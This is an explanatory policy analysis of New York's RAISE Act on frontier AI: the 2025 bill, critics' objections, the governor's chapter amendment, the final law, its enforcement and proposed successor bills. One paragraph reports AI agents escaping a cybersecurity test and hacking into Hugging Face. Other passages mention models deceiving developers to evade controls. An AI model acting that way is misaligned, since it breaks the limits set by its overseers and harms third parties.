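The AI Alliance (2025), whose members include IBM and Meta, made a stronger criticism of the thresholds. It argued that computing power is a poor measure of risk because smaller, more efficient models already compete with the largest ones. This problem was especially serious in Print B, which covered a model only if it exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost. As computing gets cheaper, a model could exceed 10²⁶ operations for $99 million and not be covered. The bill would then cover too few models, the opposite of what the American Innovators Network feared.

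The alliance also predicted "a de facto ban" on large open models, whose weights anyone can download, and said developers would keep them out of New York. Print B didn't forbid open release, and its cybersecurity duties applied only to models within the developer's control. But developers had to test whether others could modify or misuse their models, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards. If an open model without safeguards could help someone build a biological weapon, the bill's deployment ban might well have stopped its release. Whether blocking such a release would be a drawback or the purpose of the law depends on how much the model really helps, which the uplift trials try to measure.

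Bores answered the wider threat that companies would leave by saying that Wall Street hadn't moved to Delaware after New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial firms in 2017. Moving offices wouldn't have helped AI companies anyway, because the bill applied to any model operating in the state. A company could escape the requirements only by refusing to serve New Yorkers, which would mean giving up a very large market to avoid a fairly small expense.

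### Answering for other people's misuse

Both sides of the dispute used comparisons to cars. The joint memo of 12 May compared the bill to holding a manufacturer responsible for every accident on the road. In a separate letter, the trade group CCIA (2025) argued that if a mechanic modifies an engine and it explodes, the mechanic should pay, not the engine maker. Gounardes talked instead about seatbelts and airbags. These comparisons are compatible, since a carmaker that isn't liable for a drunk driver's crash may still be liable for leaving out the seatbelts.

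The critics' version fitted the first print of the bill better. Under print B's stricter test, which required the misuse to be foreseeable and reasonably preventable, the engine maker in CCIA's example would usually escape liability. The AI Alliance called these concepts "untested". American courts routinely use foreseeability and alternative design in negligence and product cases, but they have little experience of applying them to AI.

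The word "liability" was also misleading, because the bill didn't let victims sue and penalized developers only for breaking their own duties, such as having a safety plan and appropriate safeguards. A developer could therefore be fined when nobody had been hurt, or owe nothing under the act after a disaster it had taken reasonable steps to prevent.

CCIA also objected to a clause cancelling contract terms that shifted liability to users, and said open-source developers couldn't function without such terms. The clause in the first print, on the New York State Senate's site, was narrower and cancelled only terms about violations of the act itself. Print B dropped the clause and added a sentence allowing developers to argue that someone else was responsible. Yet on 17 June CCIA (2025) urged Hochul to veto the bill, arguing in part that it would eliminate developers' existing legal protections,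 and National Law Review repeated the claim two weeks later.

Rinehart thought the whole approach was mistaken. He argued that the real danger lies in access to the materials for weapons, that malicious users can get around a model's training, and that the best protections are now outside the model, in content filters and live monitoring. Print B would have allowed those protections, since it required reasonable safeguards without specifying where they should go. His point about malicious users is harder to answer. Print B didn't attribute harm from a misuse to the developer if no reasonable precaution could have prevented or reduced the misuse, so the developer of an open model might have argued that it wasn't responsible because its model was impossible to safeguard. The state would presumably have replied that keeping the weights private was itself a reasonable security measure.

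## What the governor changed and what became law

The New York legislature sent the RAISE Act to Governor Hochul on 9 December 2025, nearly six months after passing it. She signed it ten days later, once legislative leaders had agreed to replace almost all of its text in the new year.

The replacement was a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes one the governor has signed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes this as a way for the governor to negotiate changes with legislative leaders and the sponsor. The governor has more leverage in these talks because she can veto the bill if they fail.

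### The deal with Hochul

Hochul first proposed a near copy of California's SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, the legislators couldn't accept it, and for a while the talks seemed stuck. The legislators eventually accepted California's text as the base and won a few additions.

Hochul gave her reasons in Approval Memo 76 (BillTrack50, *NY S06953*). *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her complaint that the June bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The Reason Foundation and Anthropic's Jack Clark had made much the same complaint.

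Gounardes told City & State that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country". The claim was defensible because the agreed text had California's main duties and a little more, but it was much weaker than the bill he had voted for in June. His announcement on the New York State Senate's site obscured this. It presented fines of $3 million for repeat violations as an increase. That was true compared with California's law, but the June bill had set the maximum at $30 million. Tech:NYC (2025), a technology trade group, thanked Hochul and called the alignment with California "a positive step".

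### How the amendment passed

Gounardes also sponsored the amending bill, S8828. The Senate passed it on 28 January 2026 by 58 votes to 1, the same margin as in June. The transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026) records no debate and no remarks from Gounardes. Jeremy Cooney, who had cast the only vote against the original bill, was presiding and did not vote against S8828. Mark Walczyk, a Republican, cast the only vote against it. He also cast the only vote against five other bills on the same list, so his vote is poor evidence of his views on AI.

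The Assembly passed the amendment on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March as Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendment moved the effective date to 1 January 2027, but the June text had been due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after Hochul signed that text. Read literally, the original RAISE Act, including its deployment ban, was in force for eight days. Nobody appears to have tried to enforce it.

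### The two texts compared

The final law is Article 44-B of the General Business Law. The table compares it with print B, using the text of S8828 published by the New York State Senate.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law | Origin of the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing, plus some distilled models | More than 10²⁶ operations, at any cost | California |
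| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | California |
| Harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | California |
| Unsafe deployment | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No general ban | California |
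| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | June bill |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | California for the first violation, New York for later ones |
| State oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office that can write rules | New York negotiations |

#### Coverage and harm

The law no longer has a cost test for models, so very large models can't fall outside it just because computing gets cheaper. But the revenue test for developers created a new gap, because a company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model with almost no revenue. City & State noted that the old spending test would have covered such companies, as well as developers in countries like China, who tend to have lower revenues.

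Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the fines in Article 44-B apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no penalty under the article.

The lower casualty threshold broadens the definition, but most of the other changes narrow it. The harm must come from a single incident. A model acting without meaningful human oversight counts only if it carries out a cyberattack or something equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, whereas print B covered many more crimes. The final law also excludes risks from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere. It adds one new route to catastrophe, a model evading the control of its developer or user. The other changes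 probably matter more than the lower threshold, because few disasters are likely to kill or injure between 51 and 99 people.

#### The safety plan and the lost ban

Large developers must still publish a safety plan, which the final law calls a "frontier AI framework". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that New York and California require identical frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk. But the New York negotiators won two small wording changes. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while Hochul's draft had required them to describe only how they approach it.

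Removing the ban on unreasonably risky deployment ended the argument over what "unreasonable" meant. The law instead requires a large developer to follow its own plan and allows fines if it doesn't. This gives companies much more certainty, but a company with a strict plan can break the law by doing something that a company with a lax plan is free to do, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The new office could limit this problem by writing rules on what a plan must contain, though its express power to add requirements concerns reporting and publication.

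The one remaining ban on deployment is administrative. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without registering and paying its share of the office's costs. The office can charge $1,000 for each day a developer fails to register.

#### Incident reports

Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Hochul had wanted to extend to California's 15 days. Developers must also report when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

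The list of reportable incidents is much shorter, though. Print B included events that merely increased the risk of critical harm, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. Under the final law, stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or physical injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. These limits largely meet Clark's objection that companies would have to report too much.

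*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, escaped a cybersecurity test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Print B would probably have required OpenAI to report this, since the controls had failed and the agents had done something nobody asked them to do. It is unclear whether the final law would have. Unless someone was hurt, OpenAI would have had to report the break-out only if the agents had deceived the company, and it could argue that the test was designed to elicit such behaviour.

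#### Fines and the new office

The maximum fines fell by 90%. A first fine could be at most about 0.2% of a year's sales for a company with just over $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Berman and Oberfield call the stakes "modest". The June bill also let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation, while Article 44-B mentions only fines.

The office is the sponsors' biggest gain. It sits in the Department of Financial Services, which has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office can write rules and demand further disclosures, so it could settle some of the compliance questions that print B would have left to lawsuits. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers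 must also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house.

### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $150 million on computing to train a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Both texts cover the company. Before release, it finds that people with little biology training write much better plans for producing a dangerous virus when they use the model. The company adds filters to block such requests, but its testers can still sometimes get past them.

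Under the June 2025 text, the company would have had to decide whether releasing the model with imperfect filters posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If it did, the company could not have released the model or used it in-house for ordinary work. If the company had released it and a court had later found the risk unreasonable, the company could have faced a fine of up to $10 million and an order to withdraw the model, even if nobody had been hurt. It would also have had to keep detailed records of the tests. The worrying result alone would not have been a reportable incident, though a critical failure of the filters might have been.

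Under the final law, if the company had promised in its own safety plan not to release any model with this ability until the filters passed a certain test, releasing one before then would be a violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. If the plan allowed weaker filters, the company could release the model. By the time of release, it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. It could redact details that might endanger the public, but it could not mislead people about the danger.

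The company could also loosen its plan before releasing the model. It would have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, so the model could be on sale before the public saw the justification. The company would not have to file an incident report, because no harm had yet happened. If it kept the model for its own use instead, it would have to include its assessment of the danger in its next summary to the state.

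Its lawyers might argue that the model only repeated information available elsewhere, which the law excludes. That would be hard to maintain if uplift trials showed that people using the model did much better than people using only the internet.

### Preparing to enforce the law

The new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September, Hochul named its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney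 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The two offices will need to work closely together. Developers send their incident reports to DIGIT, but only James can sue for the larger fines, and the law merely requires DIGIT to consider passing reports to her. She may also hear from employees through a portal that her office publicised in September for technology workers with information about dangerous or illegal AI development. The portal does not provide the protection from retaliation that Gounardes cut from the bill in June 2025.

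The public will learn much less. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) pointed out that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2028 DIGIT must produce an annual report, but the information on incidents will be anonymous and combined. Secrecy may make companies more candid and hide security weaknesses from attackers, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether DIGIT responds properly. Narayan proposes that New York share the reports confidentially with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

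At the news conference in September, Hochul also said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Governor Newsom of California had made a similar proposal, as had two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, whose bill would require developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. Neither version of the RAISE Act requires this, despite what Gounardes implied in his speech. A kill switch would let a developer shut down a model on its own computers, but not copies of an open model that other people have downloaded.

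### The burden on companies and federal action

Copying California's law addressed much, but not all, of the 2025 complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the remaining provisions "a marked departure" from California's. For example, private companies must disclose anyone who owns 5% or more of them, and DIGIT can add reporting requirements later.

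Illinois has added a third law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says it goes further than New York's law by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Some conservatives have warmed to the basic approach. Will Rinehart of AEI opposed the 2025 bill, but the think tank's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for such a fast-changing technology.

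The Trump administration still objects. In September a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Eight days before Hochul signed the act, Trump had ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force would have to win in court to block one. Berman and Oberfield expected challenges to New York's law "early and often", but none appears to have reached a court by early December 2026.

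Congress could override the law directly. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft that would override it for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, including New York's, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That blocking power would be much like the deployment ban that Hochul removed. Neither draft appears to have passed.

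### RAISE Act 2.0

Other critics think the law is too weak. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, complained that regulators still depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. He said outside investigators in the Hugging Face case had only a few days and limited access to company information. His comments appear in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), an article on the bill that Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced in late October 2026.

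Their bill, S10731, would restore much of what the first act lost. It would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, whatever their revenue. State-licensed independent examiners would check companies' safety practices and risk assessments. This is a stronger version of the audits that Gounardes dropped in June 2025. Developers would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk, even if no one had been injured. The attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York.

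The bill also goes well beyond the original. Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and DIGIT could limit the computing power they used for training and automated research when this was necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Snyder argues that without such limits, companies may develop models faster than they can make them safe, especially as AI takes over more of the research. But the power would revive the 2025 dispute over vagueness in a harder form, since officials would have to decide when a limit was "necessary" before any harm had occurred, and a mistake could hold back a company's whole research programme. Developers might also move their training to another state, which is easier than giving up customers in New York.

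The legislature's two-year session ends in 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027 for it to go any further.
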